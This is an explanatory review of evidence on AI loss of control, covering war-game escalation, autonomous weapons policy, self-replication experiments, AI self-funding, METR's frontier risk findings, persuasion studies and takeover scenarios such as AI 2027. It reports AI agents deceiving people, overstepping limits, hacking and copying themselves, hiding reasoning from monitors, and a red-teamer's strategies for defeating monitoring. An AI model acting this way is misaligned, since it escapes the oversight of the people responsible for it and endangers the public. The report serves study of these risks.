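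One objection is that a model in a war game may only be playing the part the game calls for. It was trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy and fiction, and a launch in the game kills nobody. Payne agrees that the scenarios are artificial and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues say their questions are not meant to resemble real use, and that a military system with its own instructions, documents and tools could behave differently.

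Payne replies that the models did not merely copy the Cold War. Each model played both sides, and different models behaved very differently when given the same background. This is good evidence that the background didn't determine the results, but it doesn't show that any of the models would behave the same way in a real command centre.

A stronger reply is that if models behave differently in deployment, a test in which they show restraint is no more reliable than one in which they escalate. A real military system would also receive a role, a description of the enemy and a deadline, and Payne's results suggest that such details can greatly change a model's behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into real servers when they were only trying to pass a test.

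So neither study shows how often a deployed system would recommend a nuclear strike, and the developers have since released newer models. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a model which seems cautious in peacetime will stay cautious in a crisis.

### Pressure from smaller wars

Most research on AI and war concerns conflict between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts deserve more attention. In 2024, there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

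They suggest that smaller wars could make a loss of control more likely in three ways. An army that is short of time and soldiers may deploy a system before anyone has made it safe. A government whose institutions are collapsing may let AI systems take over intelligence work, coordination and decisions, which gives a misaligned system more access. When many AI systems and people interact on a battlefield, it is hard to notice that one system has gone wrong, identify it and stop it.

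Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their three main hypotheses and decline to put even rough numbers on it. It depends on smaller countries or armed groups getting AI systems capable enough to escape control, perhaps because developers release them openly. The effect might also be small because, among other reasons they give, commanders want predictable weapons and AI could help outsiders monitor a war. They are more confident that smaller wars make great-power conflict more likely by drawing in rival powers.

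The pressure to deploy quickly is the most convincing of the three mechanisms. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, which gives each side a reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. But these drones run narrow programs for steering and recognising targets. They show that war can push people to give up direct control of a weapon, but not that it will lead them to deploy a system that resists being switched off.

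### Rules and programmes in late 2026

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. These seven promises are valuable, but they mainly concern the final decision. A government could keep its promise and still rely on AI to warn of an attack and recommend a response. Other governments would also struggle to check what software runs inside a command centre.

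The wider system of nuclear agreements is weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that countries may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on most other nuclear or AI questions.

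For other weapons, countries have only agreed to start writing rules. At UN talks in Geneva on November 21, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the text says "elaborate". Every member must consent to the instrument, so any one country can block it.

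Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump told the US armed forces and security agencies in June to adopt AI faster. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes together. He said the war in Ukraine had shown the need for a system that can adapt quickly, according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*.

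A Pentagon memo of November 30 sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, about a year before the UN text is due. The Pentagon plans to choose a commander by January 7 and needs Congress to pass legislation to establish the command fully. If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, as quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

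The command's name doesn't show how much authority AI will have. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, and a drone flown by a person on the ground counts as unmanned. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

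### How better systems earn more authority

In all these cases, an AI system is dangerous mainly because people have given it authority. It might control a weapon directly, which is the kind of access that Stix and colleagues want to restrict. Or it might advise officers who rarely disagree with it, which is the kind of power that Patel describes.

A very skilled system without that authority might still cause harm by breaking into a warning network and faking an attack, which would fit the capability view. But it would have to reach networks that armed forces try to keep separate from the internet, and fool several kinds of sensor at once. A trusted AI adviser could cause harm by mistake with far fewer obstacles in the way.

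Capability still matters, because armies give more authority to systems that perform well. Suppose an AI adviser is wrong once in every 100 recommendations, and careful officers catch nine out of ten of its mistakes. Then one in every 1,000 recommendations is a mistake that gets through. If a new version is wrong only once in 1,000 and the officers stop checking, mistakes get through at the same rate, even though the system is ten times more accurate. If the army then uses it for ten times as many decisions, people will act on ten times as many mistakes.

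Governments may also give AI this authority deliberately. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would really order a strike that could destroy both countries, but has less reason to doubt a machine that launches automatically. Automatic launch also makes a false alarm far more dangerous, because no human would be there to question it, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

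## Can an AI keep itself running and pay its way?

An AI adviser in a command centre runs on the army's computers, and the army can switch it off. Nearly every AI agent today is in the same position, because someone else owns its computers and pays to run them. This limits how long a misbehaving system can do damage, whereas one with its own computers and income might be able to continue for years.

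Extra time matters most when any single attempt would probably fail. Suppose a rogue system has a 0.5% chance each month of causing a disaster. If people stop it after a week, the chance that it has succeeded is about 0.1%. After five years, the chance is:

1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 26%

To last that long, the system would need computers, a way to pay for or take them, and a copy of its own weights. Without the weights, an agent that relies on a company's model stops working when the company closes its account, however much money it has. Closing an account doesn't stop an agent that runs on a stolen or openly released model.

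### METR's estimate of a rogue population

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) considered what might happen if AI agents that nobody controlled used their income to get more computing power and run more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to their doing this on a large scale. METR calculated that the agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals trick companies into sending them money.

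That figure is at the high end of what the evidence supports. Victims reported losing about $2.9 billion to this fraud in 2023, according to the FBI, and 5% of that is $145 million. The FBI's broader worldwide tally is roughly $5.5 billion a year, and a 5% share would give the agents $275 million, but that tally includes attempted thefts that failed. Criminals also keep less than their victims lose, since banks recover some of the money.

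Even the lower figure would buy a lot of computing power. If a high-end AI chip costs $2 an hour to rent, $145 million pays for:

$145 million ÷ ($2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 8,300 chips for a year

This is about four times as many processors as the fictional Sable started with after its escape, but far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of chips in a leading developer's data centres. METR also estimated that gaming graphics cards, which anyone can buy in a shop, provided about 10% of the world's computing power for running AI models. That share has probably fallen since, because companies have bought data-centre chips so quickly.

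METR nevertheless gave this threat lower priority than others because it wasn't clear that such agents would ever become an important danger. They would first need a capable model outside its developer's control. They would then have to compete with human criminals and with businesses using AI legally, while the police and banks tried to stop them.

The first of these conditions is easier to meet now. Anyone can download open models that are good enough for serious security work, such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the July intrusion. Models have also become much better at breaking into other computers, so a rogue system might not need to earn money at all.

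### Copying itself onto other computers

Self-replication would make an AI system harder to shut down because people would have to find every copy. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the abilities that self-replication requires, such as obtaining resources, copying the weights and keeping a copy running. The models succeeded at many of these but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

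About a year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence. They told an agent to break into another computer and set up a working AI model there. The results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, leaving out runs in which the model refused, show how quickly this ability improved:

| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
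|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open Chinese model, instead of copying themselves. Qwen models did copy their own weights, and the best of them succeeded in 33% of attempts. In one demonstration, a Qwen model spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without anyone intervening after the first instruction.

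The targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had a simple weakness planted by the researchers, no further defences, and enough computing power to run the model. Because the agents were following instructions, the experiment tested their ability to replicate but not whether they would choose to.

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it:

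New copies per copy = attempts before removal × chance that each attempt works

With a 33% success rate, each copy would need just over three attempts on average. When copies of a larger Qwen model attacked new targets, they succeeded 9% of the time at the second step of the chain and 6% at the third. At those rates, each copy would need about 11 to 17 attempts. Real defences would lower the success rate, and more failed break-ins would give people more chances to notice.

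Replication may not always require expensive hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman studied cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. A small model got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Small models could complete many steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

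Such a system would have no central off switch, but it might take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month, and people would have to remove about 21% of the copies every day to stop the growth. A thousand TV boxes have little computing power, so this kind of system might be more of a lasting nuisance than a quick catastrophe.

Critics say Zhou and Freeman haven't shown self-replication, because the experiments were too simple and the controlling model ran on another computer (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). The second objection matters because copies that depend on a computer elsewhere stop working when somebody disconnects it. But Zhou and Freeman present their conclusion as a forecast, and Air and colleagues had already shown models copying themselves in full on more powerful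 machines.

Companies have loosened their safety rules on replication despite this evidence. Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication, but it downgraded this trigger in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. Air and colleagues point out that OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer affects whether it can release a model. It is strange for replication to stop triggering safeguards just as models learn to do it, though there may be good reasons to focus on other abilities.

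### What the Uuk review found

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues are more cautious in their October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, and gave 25 ratings in all because some studies covered several properties.

| Property | Meaning | Ratings | Verdict |
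|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve a goal | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Agency | Planning and acting by itself | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
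| Reward hacking | Scoring well by unintended means | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that fits training but goes wrong elsewhere | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Three of the authors independently asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. If a study did badly on any of these questions, they called its evidence speculative. If they had milder doubts on most of the questions, they called the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the study's findings. They then combined the studies of each property.

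Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as a whole as "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports the risk but has serious limitations, most often because the tests were artificial. The term is not an estimate of probability. They warn that such limitations may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, since no responsible researcher would release a self-replicating system to see whether it survived.

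Replication received its lower verdict because the two studies, which tested different things, reached different conclusions. Pan and colleagues found that models could copy themselves, but they gave the model direct access to the destination computer, so it didn't have to break in. Black and colleagues also tested whether models could obtain resources and keep their copies running, and their results suggested that models still fell short.

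The review covers evidence only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the experiments by Air and colleagues. Under the review's rules, one more positive study with moderate limitations would probably raise the rating for replication to "weakly plausible". The verdict on situational awareness also looks out of date, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face knew they were taking a test and had read the paper that described it.

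Uuk and colleagues chose influential studies, and they say this choice probably favours striking positive results. Their overall verdict is modest despite this probable bias, which makes it more convincing as a description of the evidence from 2025. We can infer little from it about the models of late 2026.

### Shops without profits

A system that paid for its computers would have less need to steal them, so several groups have tested whether AI agents can make money. In 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to people who asked, and lost money. A later phase with newer models and better tools was more successful.

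Customers who set out to cheat the agent caused more trouble. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock (PYMNTS, *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 2026). A rogue system that depended on its income would face people with much stronger reasons to take its money.

Andon Labs also put an AI system in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The system ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then offered them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. The shop was still losing money in September, according to an SFGATE report summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

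Models do better in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it on its final account balance. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937.

METR gave Opus 4.7 $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible in the real economy. The model earned nothing in four runs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

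The simulation is easier because it supplies the business idea, the suppliers and the customers. In METR's test, the model had four days to think of a way to make money and find a paying customer. The result shows that a good score in a simulated business is weak evidence that a model can earn real money. But it doesn't rule out that the model could earn enough to keep itself running, because plenty of capable people would also fail that test.

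GPT-6 Astra's average balance, the best simulated result, is about $2,000 less than the $17,520 it costs to rent one high-end chip for a year at $2 an hour. The comparison is rough, because several agents can share a chip, while the largest models need many chips. Still, an agent has to earn more than it costs to run, and save some money before it can pay for another copy.

That makes growth through honest work slow. For example, a copy that costs $1,500 a month to run and earns $1,650 would need ten months to save enough for another copy's first month. By contrast, the Qwen model in the experiment by Air and colleagues took over three more machines in an afternoon. Fraud could bring in money faster than honest work, as METR assumed in 2024, but it also gives victims, banks and the police a reason to look for whoever is responsible.

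### Cryptocurrency and legal identity

Banks have to identify their customers, and an AI system isn't a legal person. It can't open an account, sign a lease or sue a customer who refuses to pay. It can use an account that belongs to a person or a company, but the owner can take the money.

Cryptocurrency avoids part of this problem because software can spend it without a bank. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an April 2026 paper, describes how an agent might support itself this way. The agent would use its earnings to pay for the model and servers it runs on, and once it had saved enough, it would rent more servers and start copies of itself. If one copy failed, others could carry on. But the agent would depend on companies that accept cryptocurrency, including one that supplies the AI model, unless the agent ran its own model.

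*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes another group's software, which follows a similar plan. The agents rent servers with Bitcoin and copy themselves onto them, following economic settings that each copy inherits. A person starts the first agent, and the rest are supposed to survive and multiply without help. The researchers tested the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market before any full-scale live use, so the agents didn't face real competitors or hosting companies that might close their accounts.

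An AI system can also become rich on paper without being good at business. In 2024 a chatbot called Truth Terminal received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. It then promoted, and held some of, a joke cryptocurrency whose total market value briefly passed $1 billion. But the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet and decided what happened to the money.

Holding cryptocurrency also doesn't protect an AI system the way owning property protects a person. The issuers of some digital currencies can freeze them, and exchanges can refuse to convert them into ordinary money. If a supplier takes the payment and delivers nothing, the system can't go to court. These obstacles matter less for buying an hour of computing than for buying a building or a power station. An AI system might therefore rent servers for a long time and still be unable to own anything that people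 couldn't take away.

Most of these limits would not apply to Patel's automated firms, because the firm itself has the bank account and signs the contracts. Its directors could still stop using the AI system if they understood the business well enough to run it without the system.

### METR's study of four AI companies

An agent inside an AI company doesn't need to earn money, because the company has one of the world's largest collections of AI chips. METR investigated what such agents could do in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them.

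METR examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt anything harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It ran benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, and it collected incidents from the companies and public documents. It also placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to look for weaknesses by acting as a malicious model.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents at the four companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

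Agents that sought more computing power usually did so to finish a task, which is what companies train them to do. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model, but the account it had been given was out of credit. Opus found a free model online and used that instead. METR found that agents facing hard tasks often deceived people or overstepped their limits, but METR knew of no flagrant attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

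The agents' main weakness was judgement. They were good at software projects where they could check their progress, but poor at stealth and at predicting what an opponent would do. Rein wrote 32 strategies for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, of which half were effective, and Anthropic's best internal models were barely better than chance at identifying the effective ones. Rein found real gaps in the monitoring, some of which Anthropic quickly fixed, but estimated that a rogue Claude would be caught within days or at most weeks.

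Taking the weights out of the company would also be harder than using its computers. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve access to the weights. A rogue agent might therefore be able to run for a while inside the company but not outside it.

The July intrusion into Hugging Face fits this picture fairly well. OpenAI's agents operated for days before the company understood what they were doing, but they didn't survive its effort to stop them. They also had far more computing power than METR's minimal rogue deployment, because OpenAI had given it to them for a test.

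METR planned to repeat the study later in 2026 with any companies willing to take part. Its November publications were narrower. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR was finding AI research abilities harder to measure. The May findings about stealth and judgement could therefore go out of date before anyone has good new measurements.

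### Fears about unreleased models

Employees of two of the four companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, think the companies are already losing control of their models. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates to Axios, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said that the companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

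Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first. There was also a debate about keeping future models for internal use only.

The most worrying claim, from Axios's sources, is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. In May, METR had found that the most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so monitors could probably catch them planning something harmful. If the internal models do this often, one of METR's main reasons for reassurance no longer holds for them.

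It is difficult to know how common this is because the sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results or failure rates. "Impossible to contain" could describe a model that escapes one badly built sandbox or a model that nobody could shut down, which are very different problems. But with so many sources, the fears are unlikely to be limited to a few unhappy employees.

Neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that had downsides, and that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This is a valid and serious objection to the internal-only proposal. Withholding a model protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but a model that tried to acquire more computing power would already be in the best place to find it.

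### Is money a separate source of danger?

An AI system trying to keep itself running on its own currently needs skill or access more than money. A system that can break into computers doesn't have to rent them, and one running inside an AI company can use the company's computers. When METR gave Opus 4.7 $5,000, the model lacked the judgement to turn the money into an income.

An agent that writes excellent software might still struggle to get paid, because customers want somebody they can hold responsible and banks want a legal owner for the account. Better models will probably be better at finding work, but greater skill won't make them legal persons, so they will still have to use other people's accounts, rely on cryptocurrency or deceive somebody.

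Giving an AI agent a large budget creates a separate danger. A mediocre agent with $50 million can order equipment and hire experts to do things that the same model could never do with only a rented server. This danger comes from a decision by the agent's owner, who could have set a spending limit or required a person to approve large payments.

Income also has more effect on how long a harmful system can last than on how fast it can act. The deletions of live data took seconds and cost nothing. A slow project such as Sable's needs somebody to pay for the computers every month, and each payment leaves a record with a company that can refuse the next one.

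## Can an AI win helpers and political power?

Paying people is only one way to get their help. People might also help an AI system because they are fond of it, because it has persuaded them, or because somebody in authority has told them to follow its instructions. A system could gain three kinds of support in these ways:

| What the AI system gains | How fast it could come | How people could undo it |
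|---|---|---|
| A helper for a single task | Minutes to days | The helper can refuse the next task but may be unable to reverse the first |
| A following, meaning many people who keep supporting it | Weeks to years | The developer can withdraw the model, but the followers remain |
| Formal authority, such as the right to spend public money or command drones | Usually years of growing trust, though a leader could grant it in a day | An owner, court or parliament can take it back, unless it has come to depend on the system |

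### People for hire

The website RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, lets AI agents offer people money for tasks the agents can't do themselves. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing in Porto that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Someone did it, although the listing gave no reason.

RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire, but AI agents don't seem to be hiring many of them. The researcher Iman YeckehZaare examined 779 listings and found that 676 (87%) were labeled "human" and only 72 (9%) named an AI agent as the customer. Nobody can check these labels. In Budapest, a worker earned $70 for holding up a sign that said an AI had hired them, but the real customer was an artist trying out the site.

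AI systems can also get help by lying. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers carried out some of the steps for the model, so the test is stronger evidence that it could invent an excuse than that it could run an operation on its own.

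Small, odd jobs are easy to fill as long as they look harmless. A dangerous job would pay more, but people would also ask more questions about it.

### What the persuasion experiments found

An AI system that can't pay people might persuade them instead. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points relative to a control group.

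The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Extra training in persuasion increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. Training a model with ten times as much computation had a smaller effect, adding about 1.6 points, and tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point. With extra training in persuasion, a small open model that could run on a laptop became as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

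Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by about 16 points, even though roughly 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

Newer models are more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. The models beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

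The models' advantage came from how much they wrote and how fast. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe a smaller effect in an experiment by Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 election, a model tried to persuade more than 2,300 Americans to support Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies, but political advertising usually has an even smaller effect than the model did, shifting vote choices by less than one percentage point.

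Most of these effects faded:

| What the AI tried to change | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Policy opinions, 2025 study | About 9 points | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Support for a US presidential candidate | 2 to 3 points | About a third after one month |
| Policy opinions, 2026 study | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Donations from a £1 bonus | 21 pence more | No detectable effect on a new donation after about 4.5 months |

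The fading seems to slow down. If people kept losing 60% of the remaining effect every month, only 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the 2026 study found about 15%. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments. Still, a small part of a single conversation's effect may last a long time.

These participants had all agreed to take part in a study, whereas a rogue system would have to get strangers to argue about politics with it for ten minutes. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to a popular chatbot every week, so the company that trains it has far more opportunity to sway the public than an escaped copy on a rented server. People may also be harder to persuade if they distrust the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less convincing to people who thought it was politically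 biased.

### From an opinion to an act

People who change their opinion don't always act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) tested whether AI models can get people to act, using 14,779 participants and real petitions that had to be signed with a name and email address. In two experiments, a conversation with an AI model made participants 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign.

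Those are large effects, but the models mostly got signatures from people who already supported the cause. The methods that changed the most minds also differed from those that collected the most signatures. For example, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight methods for getting signatures, although it still worked.

A petition takes a minute to sign and carries almost no risk. Someone who helps with a serious crime could go to prison, may have to keep it secret for months, and has plenty of time to change their mind. The experiments didn't test anything like this, for ethical reasons.

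Suppose that willingness to help with such a crime follows a bell curve, and that one person in 10,000 is willing. In the second petition experiment, the conversations raised support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations. If an AI system could raise willingness to commit a crime by the same amount, which is a generous assumption, the share would grow to about 1.8 in 10,000. After talking to a million people, the system would have:

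- about 180 willing helpers, of whom 100 were willing before it said anything
- about 999,820 people who had refused, any of whom might call the police

Based on these numbers, an AI system recruiting helpers would do better to look for people who are already willing than to try to change anyone's mind, and it would need to find them without asking everyone else.

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot companion, which encouraged his plan. But Chail came up with the plan himself, and the chatbot encouraged it because its makers had built it to agree with users. An AI system with a goal of its own would have to find someone like Chail and keep that person reliable, which is much harder than finding someone to do a trivial task like walking in circles.

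### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

An AI system can gain a following without seeking one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested online under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI made GPT-4o available again within days.

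The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a small number of committed people can look like a mass movement. Other users also complained, but these accounts were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's customers.

The campaign continued for months. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. But OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and this time the protests didn't save it. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is still hundreds of thousands of people on a service of ChatGPT's size.

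*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers this kind of attachment a safety problem because it leads users to oppose a model's removal. The two outcomes suggest that the problem is real but limited. Users delayed the retirement by half a year, but OpenAI only had to keep an old product running. A company that had found a dangerous flaw in a model would have a much stronger reason to ignore users' objections.

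Few people have made a real sacrifice for an AI system. One was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. He invited a lawyer to speak with it and went public, and Google fired him. An employee with Lemoine's convictions and access to a model's weights could do more for an AI system than thousands of people posting online.

An AI's followers would also be harder to defeat if they had its weights. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it kept the only copies. If a developer releases a model openly, the model's admirers can keep running it after everyone else decides to stop.

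### Trust comes first in *AI 2027*

Companies already give AI systems small amounts of authority. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, reported on a San Francisco shop where Claude managed the staff. The shop's owners could overrule a firing or remove Claude from the job.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, imagines governments lending AI systems so much authority that they can't take it back. It has two endings. In the darker one:

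1. In late 2027, the fictional American company OpenBrain finds evidence that its best system, Agent-4, has been deceiving it. A committee of executives and officials votes to keep using Agent-4, because a Chinese rival is close behind.
2. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.
3. American leaders come to rely on Agent-5's advice. To keep up with China, they let it direct the building of huge numbers of robots and weapons.
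4. China has done the same with its own misaligned system. The two systems negotiate a peace deal, and both countries accept a jointly designed successor that is supposed to enforce it. In fact, the successor serves the two systems.
5. In 2030, when robots can run the economy without people, the joint system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The AI systems spend more than two years gaining authority before the killing, which takes hours. They behave well for as long as they need people. For most of those two years, people could still refuse to give them authority, but they make their first mistake after a clear warning.

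Trust also helps the AI systems meet RAND's requirement that they be able to keep operating without people. In *AI 2027*, governments help build the robots they need for this because the governments want to win a race.

Other scenarios need much less trust. Sable works in secret and causes a pandemic before people have given it any public authority. A secret campaign can start at any time, but one discovery might end it. In *AI 2027*, leaders already know about the system and have seen evidence against it, so more evidence would help only if they were willing to act on it.

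The ending depends on demanding assumptions: Agent-5 is superhuman at persuasion and strategy, two rival AI systems reach a deal and keep it secret, and neither government can independently check what its advisers are doing. The race is easier to believe, because leaders in both countries have their own reasons to give AI systems authority, even before the AI has persuaded them of anything.

In the other ending, the committee stops using Agent-4, and OpenBrain builds systems that obey people. Humanity survives, but a small group of executives and officials controls the most powerful technology in the world.

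### People who seize power with obedient AI

An AI system that does exactly what it is told can still help end a democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes three ways this could happen. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into AI systems that other people use. Or a few people could have sole access to AI systems far better than everyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

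In all three cases, a person uses the AI system to seize power. Solving the alignment problem wouldn't prevent this, because the system is already doing what that person wants.

Hadshar gave two examples on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In one, the chief executive of an AI company tells the company's models to build a secret loyalty to the chief executive into the next generation, which passes it on to the one after. The company then sells its models to the government and armed forces. In the other, a head of state openly demands that government AI systems obey the head of state instead of the constitution, and later uses them to cancel an election.

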